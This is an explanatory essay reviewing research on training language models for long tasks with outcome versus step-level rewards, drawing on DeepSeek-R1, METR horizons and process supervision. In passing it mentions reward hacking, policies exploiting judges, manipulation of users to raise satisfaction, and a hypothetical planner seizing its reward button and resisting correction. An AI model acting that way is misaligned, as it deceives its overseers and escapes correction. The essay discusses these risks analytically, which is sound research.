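Some people in online debates about alignment draw a safety argument from the same facts. They hold that no optimiser with realistic computing power will find a policy for a distant reward unless something guides it, such as a well-structured environment, extra rewards along the way or a good model of the world, and that the apparent counterexamples all had a lot of this guidance. Because guidance steers the search toward some policies, they argue, people can predict the result of training better than they could predict the result of a search through every possible policy.

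Critics of this argument accept that an unguided search would find nothing, but question how much the guidance reveals about what a search will find. Future methods might generate their own guidance for any reward. A search could also be structured enough to succeed and still produce results its designers didn't expect. For example, someone who read the code of MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and plans with it, could predict that it would play chess to win, but not which strategies it would use. Defenders of the original argument accept this, but answer that MuZero's search is still far from unguided.

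Evidence from language models favours the first half of the argument, since they have learned from a reward at the end when pretraining provided the guidance. The evidence for the second half is mixed. Yue and colleagues' trained models mostly stayed within what their base models could already write, as the argument would predict. But this is not much of a guarantee, because a base model trained on much of the web can write an enormous range of things, including ways of deceiving a judge.

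Some people think powerful AI may not need long-term credit assignment at all, though this is disputed. People or other AI systems could point out the useful actions or supervise the reasoning directly. Alternatively, a model trained only to predict difficult text might have to acquire something like the methods people use to plan. People learn to plan a decade ahead without living through many decades and comparing the results.

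DeepSeek-R1-Zero also suggests that credit assignment can be very crude. GRPO, its training algorithm, gave every token in a solution the same credit, and the model still learned to solve long problems. This probably worked because the base model already wrote many of the steps correctly, and because 16 attempts at the same question are easy to compare. A task done only once, such as moving a firm's customer records, doesn't provide a group of attempts to compare.

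### What "feedback alone" can mean

The original argument concludes that feedback alone will not teach a goal such as being helpful. This is close to true for a network with random weights on any task that takes many correct tokens, because the network has to learn everything from the reward. A pretrained model already has knowledge, so learning from feedback alone can only mean that all its new information comes from the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned this way, after earlier training on 14.8 trillion tokens and with a large supply of questions with known answers.

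In the migration example, an assistant that gets each step right half the time would succeed at least once in about 6 percent of groups of 64 attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would succeed at least once in almost every group. If a developer could run practice migrations on copied records and automatically check that every record and permission had arrived, they could train either assistant from the final result. However, most of the first assistant's early attempts would be wasted.

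The check still determines what the assistant learns. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 46.6 percent on a test of following instructions, below its base model's 58.6 percent. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, more helpful, DeepSeek added example conversations and a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of replies that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 percent on the same test.

The researchers used this preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because they found that longer training with it could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the model had no difficulty finding rewards, but it got worse at programming problems as its helpfulness reward kept rising. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the obstacle to scaling up this kind of training is the lack of a reliable reward for tasks such as writing.

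## What happens when a task takes dozens or hundreds of steps?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from questions that its base model already answered correctly some of the time. Such successes are rarer on longer tasks, so the argument that sparse feedback makes learning hard should be strongest there. The best recent evidence for this is *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, a September 2026 paper. It presents a theorem about how the training signal weakens as tasks get longer, and experiments in which training on final results alone made almost no progress.

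### How the signal weakens

GRPO and similar algorithms use a sample of trajectories to estimate which change to the network would raise the expected reward. This estimate, the policy gradient, varies from one trajectory to the next. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. Averaging over N trajectories multiplies the ratio by √N, so if the ratio for a single trajectory is 0.01, the algorithm needs about 10,000 trajectories to reach a ratio of 1.

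The theorem covers tasks with n intermediate results. The model reaches each one with probability p, provided it has already reached the results on which that one depends. If the only reward is for finishing the whole task, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single trajectory shrinks in proportion to

√(pⁿ)

A trajectory affects the estimate only if it succeeds, which happens with probability pⁿ. The estimate's average is therefore proportional to pⁿ and its standard deviation to √(pⁿ), so their ratio is proportional to √(pⁿ). The algorithm needs roughly 1/pⁿ trajectories to raise this ratio to about 1.

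This is also the average number of attempts per success in the migration example, so the theorem mainly restates the problem of rare successes in terms of the training algorithm. As with coverage on the combination lock, this number grows exponentially only if p stays fixed, and it falls quickly as training makes the model more reliable at single steps.

### Rewarding each turn for its own progress

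The paper's remedy, progressive point matching, needs one reference solution for each training task. The researchers list the intermediate results in that solution, such as a lemma in a proof, and call them reasoning points. They then divide the model's attempt into segments and count the points it has reached by the end of each. A segment's reward is the increase in that count:

reward for segment k = points reached after segment k − points reached before it

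An assistant that completes seven of the migration's ten steps and then fails would earn seven points instead of nothing, and each point would go to the segment that earned it. The model doesn't have to follow the reference solution, because reaching the final answer by any route earns full marks. As long as some policy can always reach the answer, this rule ensures that the best policy under the new reward is also the best under the old one.

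Giving partial credit to the attempt as a whole makes the signal-to-noise ratio fall only as 1/√n for a task with n parts, rather than exponentially, under some conditions on how the points depend on each other. Giving each turn its own credit works better because the result of one turn no longer adds noise to the credit for another. The ratio then grows as √n if the parts are independent, and stays roughly constant as n grows if each part depends on the one before.

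Even with a constant ratio for the whole chain, the model learns almost nothing specific to the later operations until it improves at the early ones. At p = 0.5, it gets one operation right on average before its first mistake, whether the chain has 10 operations or 100. The tenth operation earns a reward in about one in 1,024 attempts. Practice on the early operations will still help with the later ones if both require the same skill.

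The researchers tested both arrangements. In one task, the model solves n separate arithmetic puzzles and gets the outcome reward only if all n are right. In the other, it applies a series of operations, such as rotations and reflections, to a grid of numbers, and each operation must be right before the next can count. In both tasks, giving credit for each turn worked better than outcome rewards, by a margin that grew exponentially with the number of turns.

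A harder test used GSM-Infinite, a program that generates maths word problems of any length. Here n is the length of the shortest path from the given facts to the answer. The researchers cut each attempt into four equal pieces, and a Gemini model judged which reference points it had reached. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved after training on 400 million tokens.

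| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical consistency of each piece | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Reference points, same credit for the whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Reference points, separate credit for each piece | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

At n = 8, the ordinary outcome reward slightly outperformed separate credit. At n = 16, where the task was twice as long, the outcome reward barely improved on the untrained model, while separate credit solved nearly five times as many problems. Premise 3 predicts this pattern.

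The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, its pass rate was zero, so outcome rewards gave it nothing to learn from. Progressive point matching still improved the model and beat the strongest rival method, which starts the model partway through a reference solution. When later allowed 16,000 tokens, the model trained with the 4,000-token limit did at least as well as one trained with 8,000. The researchers suggest that the 8,000-token limit put an answer just within reach, which encouraged the model to guess early.

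On ordinary competition maths, progressive point matching had a much smaller advantage over outcome rewards. Training with outcome rewards raised the pass rate on the training problems from 15.6 to 20.3 percent, while progressive point matching raised it to 25.8 percent. On held-out problems, the pass rate was 44.1 percent with outcome rewards and 45.9 percent with progressive point matching. Outcome rewards did better on the 2025 AIME, with 56.0 percent against 53.5 percent.

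The tasks with the clearest results are also the most artificial. A program can check each arithmetic puzzle immediately, so nobody needs to withhold the reward for one until the model has solved all the others. The models were small, and none of the tasks involved a user, a large software project or weeks of waiting. The researchers call for tests on longer interactions and on coding by agents. Their method also needs a worked solution for every task, and someone has to know what good intermediate results look like. That seems feasible for a records migration, but it is hard to see what the reference solution would be for a year of advice on a difficult decision.

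### Small error rates over many steps

Even without further training, a model has to be very reliable to finish a long task. The usual name for this problem is compounding error. As in the migration example, a chance p of getting each step right gives a chance pⁿ of completing n steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the longest task a model completes with a given chance of success s:

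H = ln s / ln p

| Chance that each step goes right | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | Almost 0 | About 7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

This arithmetic, which people often cite as a reason why language models will fail at long tasks, also means that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. A developer could see diminishing returns on short tests while the length of task the model can complete kept growing exponentially.

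The formula assumes the same error rate at every step. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The Qwen model's accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

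Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text, and the rest came from the model's own mistakes. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, and larger models were no less vulnerable. Language models learn in pretraining to continue a text the way it has been going, which may explain why mistakes lead to more mistakes.

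Models that reason at length before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also add far more numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, the largest models tested failed to add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, and with at least 80 percent accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If we treat each addition as an independent step, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 9,800 steps.

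These were the leading models of 2025, and reinforcement learning played a large part in training the ones that reason. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewards for success may have made those models less inclined simply to continue the text in front of them. If so, outcome rewards helped reduce compounding error. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those rewards. Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning also helped considerably, and the reasoning models no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have protected them from earlier mistakes.

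### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Sinha and colleagues counted a task as failed after any mistake, so their results leave out fixing mistakes, which is one of the main ways people complete long projects. As in the migration example, repair lowers the effective error rate. If a model that gets 99 percent of steps right learns to fix nine in ten of its mistakes, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent, the same gain as moving down a row in the table.

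Hamilton (2026) compares AI agents on long tasks to large animals, which have far more cells than small ones and live longer. Large animals therefore have many more chances to develop cancer, but they don't get it correspondingly often, probably because they evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. Hamilton asks whether AI agents will need something similar, because accuracy that is good enough for a short task may be far too low for a long one.

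However, agents don't always repair their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers only partly prevented old mistakes from causing new ones. An agent also can't repair mistakes it never notices, such as the dropped contact permissions in the migration.

### Does an agent's risk of failure stay constant?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents on tasks of different lengths. Its main result for each model is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is one half. To calculate it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the two hours refer to the human's time.

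In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that the results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. Success would then fall with length as radioactive material decays:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50 percent horizon. One reason to expect this is that a longer task contains more steps, any of which could end the attempt. The model implies that an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon.

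Ord has since withdrawn the claim that the risk is constant. The evidence that changed his mind came from Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve with an additional parameter, k:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

At k = 1 the risk is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what this would mean for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

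| | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 1 in 65,536 | 2.6% |

The last row matters most for sparse feedback. A model that succeeds once in 65,536 attempts would need an enormous number of trials to improve from outcome rewards, but one that succeeds 2.6 percent of the time can start learning. The data don't determine the shape of the curve at either end. Ord notes that METR's formula fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's does.

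Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves cannot show whether the risk falls during a task, because they combine many tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Average success is then 73 percent on one-hour tasks, 45 percent on four-hour tasks and 25 percent on 16-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, 73 percent success at one hour would mean only 28 percent at four hours. The combined curve therefore makes the risk appear to fall during a task, when in fact the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easier half.

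If that is the explanation, the 2.6 percent in the table is an average of long tasks that an agent often completes and long tasks that it almost never completes. The agent would learn a good deal from outcome rewards about the easier tasks and very little about the rest.

Zhao's alternative is to run an agent on the same task more than once. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, two attempts are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a similar task twice as long, because the agent is exposed to the same total risk. If the risk rises during a task, the second half of the longer task is riskier than the first, so two successes at the original task are more likely than one success at the longer task. If the risk falls, they are less likely.

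When Zhao applied this to METR's published results, no analysis gave clear evidence that the risk falls. The evidence pointed to a rising risk for all five of the strongest models in the older set of tasks. In the newer set, it pointed to a rising risk for three of the five models that Zhao could compare across separate batches of runs, but for none of the ten models when he used only tasks with human times measured from real attempts. The method also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising risk could mean that errors compound, or that the difficulty of longer tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

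### Horizons have grown anyway

Horizons have risen quickly, which should not have happened if long tasks were nearly impossible to learn. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its results with a new set of tasks and found a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's running chart of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, includes a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

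The exact figures are uncertain even below that limit. The new tasks raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, which made the growth look faster. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might reduce the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, though it said the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

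Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

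None of these corrections is large enough to eliminate the growth. The growth may still be compatible with a theorem in which learning gets exponentially harder as tasks get longer, because developers don't have to jump straight to the longest tasks. Under Ord's original model, an agent with a 60-minute horizon completes a 320-minute task about 2.5 percent of the time. In a group of 64 attempts, it has about an 80 percent chance of at least one success, which is enough for outcome rewards to begin working. Training on that task could extend the horizon and bring the next one within reach. The same agent would complete a 16-hour task about once in 65,536 attempts, so starting there would be hopeless. Lengthening the tasks gradually is similar to how Salimans and Chen trained their game-playing agent, which never had more than a short stretch left to discover.

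METR's results can't confirm this explanation because they measure what finished models can do, not how the models learned to do it. Developers seldom disclose what feedback they used for their strongest models, how long the training tasks were or how many intermediate checks they included. The growth is evidence that models are somehow learning to complete long tasks, but it doesn't establish that they learned from a single late reward.

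The choice of tasks also limits what can be inferred about helpfulness from this growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Progress still looked exponential on tasks whose results a program can check, but models were weaker on work that required judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

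Naam makes a related criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Naam thinks that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do. So horizons have grown fastest on the tasks for which developers can most easily produce frequent and accurate rewards. We would expect this if a lack of feedback were limiting progress, although clear-cut tasks may also be easier for other reasons.

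### Must anyone train on long tasks?

Some people in alignment debates argue that training on very long tasks will remain difficult because data are scarce. If a model is trained on whether its business strategy made money, for example, each result may take a year to arrive, and running many businesses at once would not shorten the wait.

One reply is that people went to the moon without having practised moon landings. They used brains that had evolved for other purposes and combined what they had learned from other work. Likewise, people have set out to build billion-dollar companies and succeeded without first training on complete examples of doing so. On this view, an AI system with enough general ability to plan would not need long-horizon rewards for the particular task.

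The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that a learner must rehearse every long task from beginning to end, but it doesn't show that people managed without feedback. NASA had one opportunity to combine the parts of the task, but it got frequent feedback on the parts themselves. Engineers tested the engines separately, astronauts trained in simulators, and Apollo 10 flew to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface two months before Apollo 11 landed.

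Some evidence suggests that language models can make the same kind of transfer. Wang, Li and colleagues' models learned single operations and then completed chains of up to five, and the models trained with progressive point matching did better with 16,000 tokens than one would expect from their shorter training attempts. Both extensions are very small compared with a year of running a business. An assistant could plausibly learn most of a records migration from exercises that take minutes, but it would still need information about which shortcuts cause trouble a month later.

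The person who gives the moon reply is not reassured by it. A capable planner could work towards getting a person to eventually approve of the result and press a reward button. That motive might be enough for it to build profitable companies without training on a thousand earlier ones. But it would also give the planner a reason to seize control of the button once it could, and developers could not then use a penalty to correct it.

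## Does judging each step work better than judging the result?

When a result takes years to arrive, or never arrives, a developer can ask someone to judge the steps instead. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the example of economic policy in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Several years of growth figures might show whether a policy worked, but that feedback would be "very slow to learn from". One person also can't take in enough of an economy to judge the policy directly. They propose iterated amplification, which builds a judgement of the whole task from judgements small enough for a person to make.

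### Building up from small questions

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a blog post about the same work, describes how this might apply to defending a computer network. Nobody can judge the entire defence at once, but a person can divide the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. They can keep dividing until the questions are as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can divide any piece of the task and answer the smallest questions.

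Training then works upwards:

1. The person answers the smallest questions, and the model learns to copy the answers.
2. The person divides a slightly larger question, has copies of the model answer the parts, and combines their answers.
3. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person moves on to larger questions.

The person and the copies of the model do a little better together than the model does alone, so the model can keep learning from their answers without anyone having to score the final result.

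Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small puzzles. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 shuffles. One way to divide the question is to ask where the item is after 32 shuffles, and then where another 32 would take it. After six halvings, each question is about a single shuffle, and the rule gives the answer.

The model trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of dividing questions and combining answers, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, these experiments replaced the person with a hand-written program that could divide every question. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can divide up real tasks.

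Mistakes could also build up from one level to the next. If the model got 1 percent of single-shuffle questions wrong, and training passed on every mistake, its answers about 64 shuffles would be right only 53 percent of the time. Accuracy did not fall this way on the puzzles, but a human helper would add mistakes of their own.

### The case against rewarding results

Stuhlmüller and Byun made a broader argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for the research organisation Ought. People often trust a plan without seeing the results of similar plans. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the procedure for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in the same way on decades-long forecasts, policy decisions and research.

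They give the example of an AI adviser to a business. A developer could train it on the returns from its past decisions, or train it to take actions that a supervisor, helped by other AI tools, approves in advance. With the second method, the developer doesn't have to wait for the returns. They also think this method is safer, because an adviser that isn't rewarded for high returns has no reason to falsify them.

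All of this depends on dividing a long task into short ones that are "independently meaningful", so that a person can demonstrate or judge each without following the rest. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that vision and language systems with separate, human-designed parts lost to networks trained end to end, in which training adjusts every part to improve the final result. Still, they hoped that a system made of understandable parts might stay understandable by rejecting any change that made a part harder to understand.

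A commenter on the Ought post asked why anyone running such a system would keep that rule, given the strong pressure to optimise end to end for the result. The commenter thought separate parts were more likely to remain in use because they save resources, as when many robots share one vision network instead of each needing its own. Another commenter replied that a system trained only on results may behave badly in unfamiliar situations, which should worry its operators too.

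The objection has held up well for tasks with results that are easy to get and reliable, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training on final answers shows. Its implications are less clear for a 30-year forecast, where there is no result to optimise. There would probably be pressure to optimise an early substitute, such as whether readers find the forecast convincing.

### Two experiments with maths problems

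*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison on a language task, using grade-school maths problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. One version of the model trained only on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. The researchers also trained reward models on each kind of feedback and used them for reinforcement learning.

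| Training | Wrong final answer (%) | At least one wrong step, among right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The models in the first two rows got nearly the same share of answers wrong, but the one trained on final answers made far more mistakes in the reasoning behind its correct answers. For example, it correctly worked out that someone who uses six face masks a day needs 12 for two days, but explained this by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Such a mistake would matter to a student, though perhaps not to someone who needs only the number. The final answers also took much less work to supply, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a worked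 solution.

The last two rows are the better test of step judgements, because imitating good solutions is different from learning from judgements of the model's own solutions. To train the step-based reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. The other reward model was trained using only the answer key. Yet the two resulting policies were about equally good, even at getting the steps right.

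The reason seems to be that the reward model trained on final answers had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a network than working out the answer itself. The comparison between the two reward models wasn't fully controlled, because the step-based one started as a copy of the other and then trained on a much smaller set of solutions.

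They also expect the two kinds of feedback to differ more outside maths. A wrong step in a maths problem usually makes the answer wrong, but manipulating a user can raise the user's reported satisfaction.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a clearer advantage for judging each step. They used MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and collected 800,000 human step labels, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a paper on datasets for detecting flawed reasoning. That is about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues had. The system solved 78 percent of a representative subset of the test problems when a reward model trained on step labels chose the solutions, substantially more than when the reward model was trained on final answers.

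OpenAI's blog post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) explains that a model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on individual steps did better than the one trained on final results, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. OpenAI described this as a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performed better, at least in maths. It added that nobody knew how far the result would extend to other subjects.

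But Lightman and colleagues compared reward models by how well they selected finished answers, not by how well they trained policies, and training is a much harder test of a reward model. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to any solution containing a certain meaningless phrase, which appears in one solution in 10,000. If the model picks the best of 100 solutions, the phrase will appear among them about 1 percent of the time. But a policy trained on the same reward model can learn to write the phrase in every solution.

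### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, lists DeepSeek's reasons besides cost for abandoning its early trial of step rewards. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Developers also have to keep retraining the judge as the policy learns to exploit it.

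*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the helpfulness reward used to train the finished model covered only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning that led to it, while the safety reward also covered the reasoning. So DeepSeek judged helpfulness, the goal in the original argument, by the result.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble after an extensive search for useful step rewards. The paper tried dividing reasoning by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scoring the pieces with a language model, fixed rules or measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards worked across three model sizes and two datasets. Even the plausible ones suited only one kind of problem, and those for linear algebra were very different from those for logic.

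The success of progressive point matching on long problems doesn't necessarily contradict these failures, because that method had a reference solution for every problem. Its judge only had to check for results that someone had already listed, which is much easier than judging an unfamiliar line of reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that step-level reward models improve credit assignment, but warns against making them the main reward because a policy can exploit their systematic errors.

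### Judging the use of tools

*PRO-Step* (2026) points out that research on judging steps still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is right. If a model searches for documents as it reasons, the judge also has to check whether the documents support what the model writes.

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested step judgements on 485 questions that required several tools, such as a search engine, a calculator and a stock-price service. A model proposed one step at a time. Annotators marked each step as right or wrong, and rewrote the wrong ones before the model continued. To compare kinds of feedback, the researchers trained reward models on separate data labelled by a language model. Reward models trained on steps ranked a correct attempt first more often than those trained on results. The improvement was 19 percent for attempts by a base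 model and 11 percent for attempts by a fine-tuned one. As in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, these reward models chose between existing attempts.

The benchmark also shows how unreliable step judges can be. Nath and colleagues asked 16 language models to choose between a wrong step and its human correction, where guessing would score 50 percent. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 80 percent, and the weakest scored 58 percent. The models were from 2024, and current ones would presumably do better.

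There may also be no clear fact about whether an agent's step was right at the time. Searching a company's website before searching the news may be sensible or a waste of time, depending on what turns up. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers therefore have to estimate the value of an agent's actions from their eventual results. One common method is to have the model continue many times from the same step and count how often it succeeds. This gives feedback on each step, but it still requires waiting for the results.

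### How reliable does a judge need to be?

In the records migration, how much information step-by-step verdicts provide depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. The table repeats the earlier comparison, in bits, between separate verdicts on the ten steps and a single verdict at the end, and adds a judge who is right about each step 80 percent of the time, with independent mistakes.

| Chance that each step goes right | Perfect judge of steps | Judge of steps who is right 80% of the time | Accurate verdict at the end |
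|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

When the assistant is bad at the task, judging each step provides hundreds of times as much information as judging the final result, even if the judge is mediocre. This advantage has almost disappeared by the time the assistant gets 90 percent of steps right, and at 99 percent, judging the result is more informative. At 99 percent accuracy, a judge who is right 80 percent of the time wrongly rejects about 25 good steps for every bad one caught.

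Random mistakes like these slow learning, but a developer can average them out with enough judgements. Consistent mistakes are worse because more judgements only reinforce them. If the owner always prefers customer lists with fewer entries, for example, the assistant will learn to merge too many customers.

Uesato and colleagues suggest rewarding results when there is a reliable and complete way to measure them, and judging steps otherwise. They give the example of computer chip design, where a program can measure a finished layout's area and power use, but judging each decision would take detailed expert knowledge. The rule is sensible, but good step judges may not exist where good measures of results are missing. Even accurate step rewards can change what a policy aims for if the developer adds them carelessly.

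### Learning to judge steps from results

If step labels are hard to get and results are easy to get, a developer might use the results to train the judge. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model read a solution, reason about it in writing, label each step as right or wrong, and say whether the final answer was right. The model earned a reward of 1 if it was right about the final answer and 0 if not, with no check on its step labels during training.

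The step labels improved anyway. After training on just 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a maths solution. An older 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human step labels from OpenAI's dataset scored 56.5. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain, because when the researchers trained a related model to solve problems instead of judging solutions, its ProcessBench score fell slightly.

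They support the experiment with two bounds on information. Let D be whether the final answer is right, Y the correct labels for all the steps, Z the model's written reasoning, R the model's internal representation of the problem before it starts writing, and P how often it misjudges the final answer:

I(Z; D | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P)

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ I(Z; D | R) − H(D | Y, R)

H(D | R) is how many bits of uncertainty about the answer remain given R, and I(Z; D | R) is how many of those bits the written reasoning supplies. H(P) is the earlier formula for the information in a verdict. The first bound means that if the model can't tell at a glance whether the answer is right, but usually can after reasoning, its reasoning must contain information about the answer. The second means that if the steps largely determine the answer, some of this information must also be about the steps.

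Suppose half the solutions are right, R contains no information about which ones, and the model misjudges 10 percent of them. Then the reasoning contains at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the answer. If the correct step labels completely determine the answer, the reasoning also contains at least 0.53 bits about those labels. But if 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the answer remain after seeing the labels, the second bound drops to 0.53 − 0.6 = −0.07 bits and guarantees nothing.

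Reasoning that consisted only of the word "wrong" could satisfy both bounds, even at their strongest, since a wrong answer implies that some step was wrong. The bounds don't require the model to identify that step. The evidence that it can comes from the experiments, including a check in which two human experts reviewed 60 judgements. A second trained version of the model had correctly located the first mistake in 47 cases and correctly explained it in 38 of those.

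Fan and colleagues identify four conditions that weaken the effect:

- The model can guess whether the answer is right without checking the steps.
- Training fails to make its verdicts on answers accurate.
- The result depends only loosely on whether individual steps were right.
- The model is poor at step-by-step checking to begin with.

One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at judging final answers, but its judgements of individual steps improved briefly and then got worse. The researchers think it had found a shortcut. In tests on agents using tools, training improved accuracy at finding the first mistake by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and every model's average stayed below 50 percent. The researchers attribute these weak results to the third condition, because agents often fail by leaving out an action or searching in unproductive places, which leaves no clearly wrong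 step to find.

The maths results fit Jia and colleagues' theorem that total rewards can teach nearly as much as step rewards. But they don't solve the problem that motivated Ought, because the judge still had to learn from thousands of known results. The method could be useful where results arrive slowly. For example, a developer with records of several thousand old migrations, including the complaints that followed, might train a judge on them and use it to assess new migrations the same day.

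### Which steps could the owner judge?

Without such a judge, the developer would have to rely on the owner and some simple programs.

| Step | Who could judge it that day | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export the old records | A program | Notes stored outside the main records |
| Check the count | A program | The right number of records with the wrong contents |
| Match old fields to new ones | The owner, using familiar customers | Fields that few customers have filled in |
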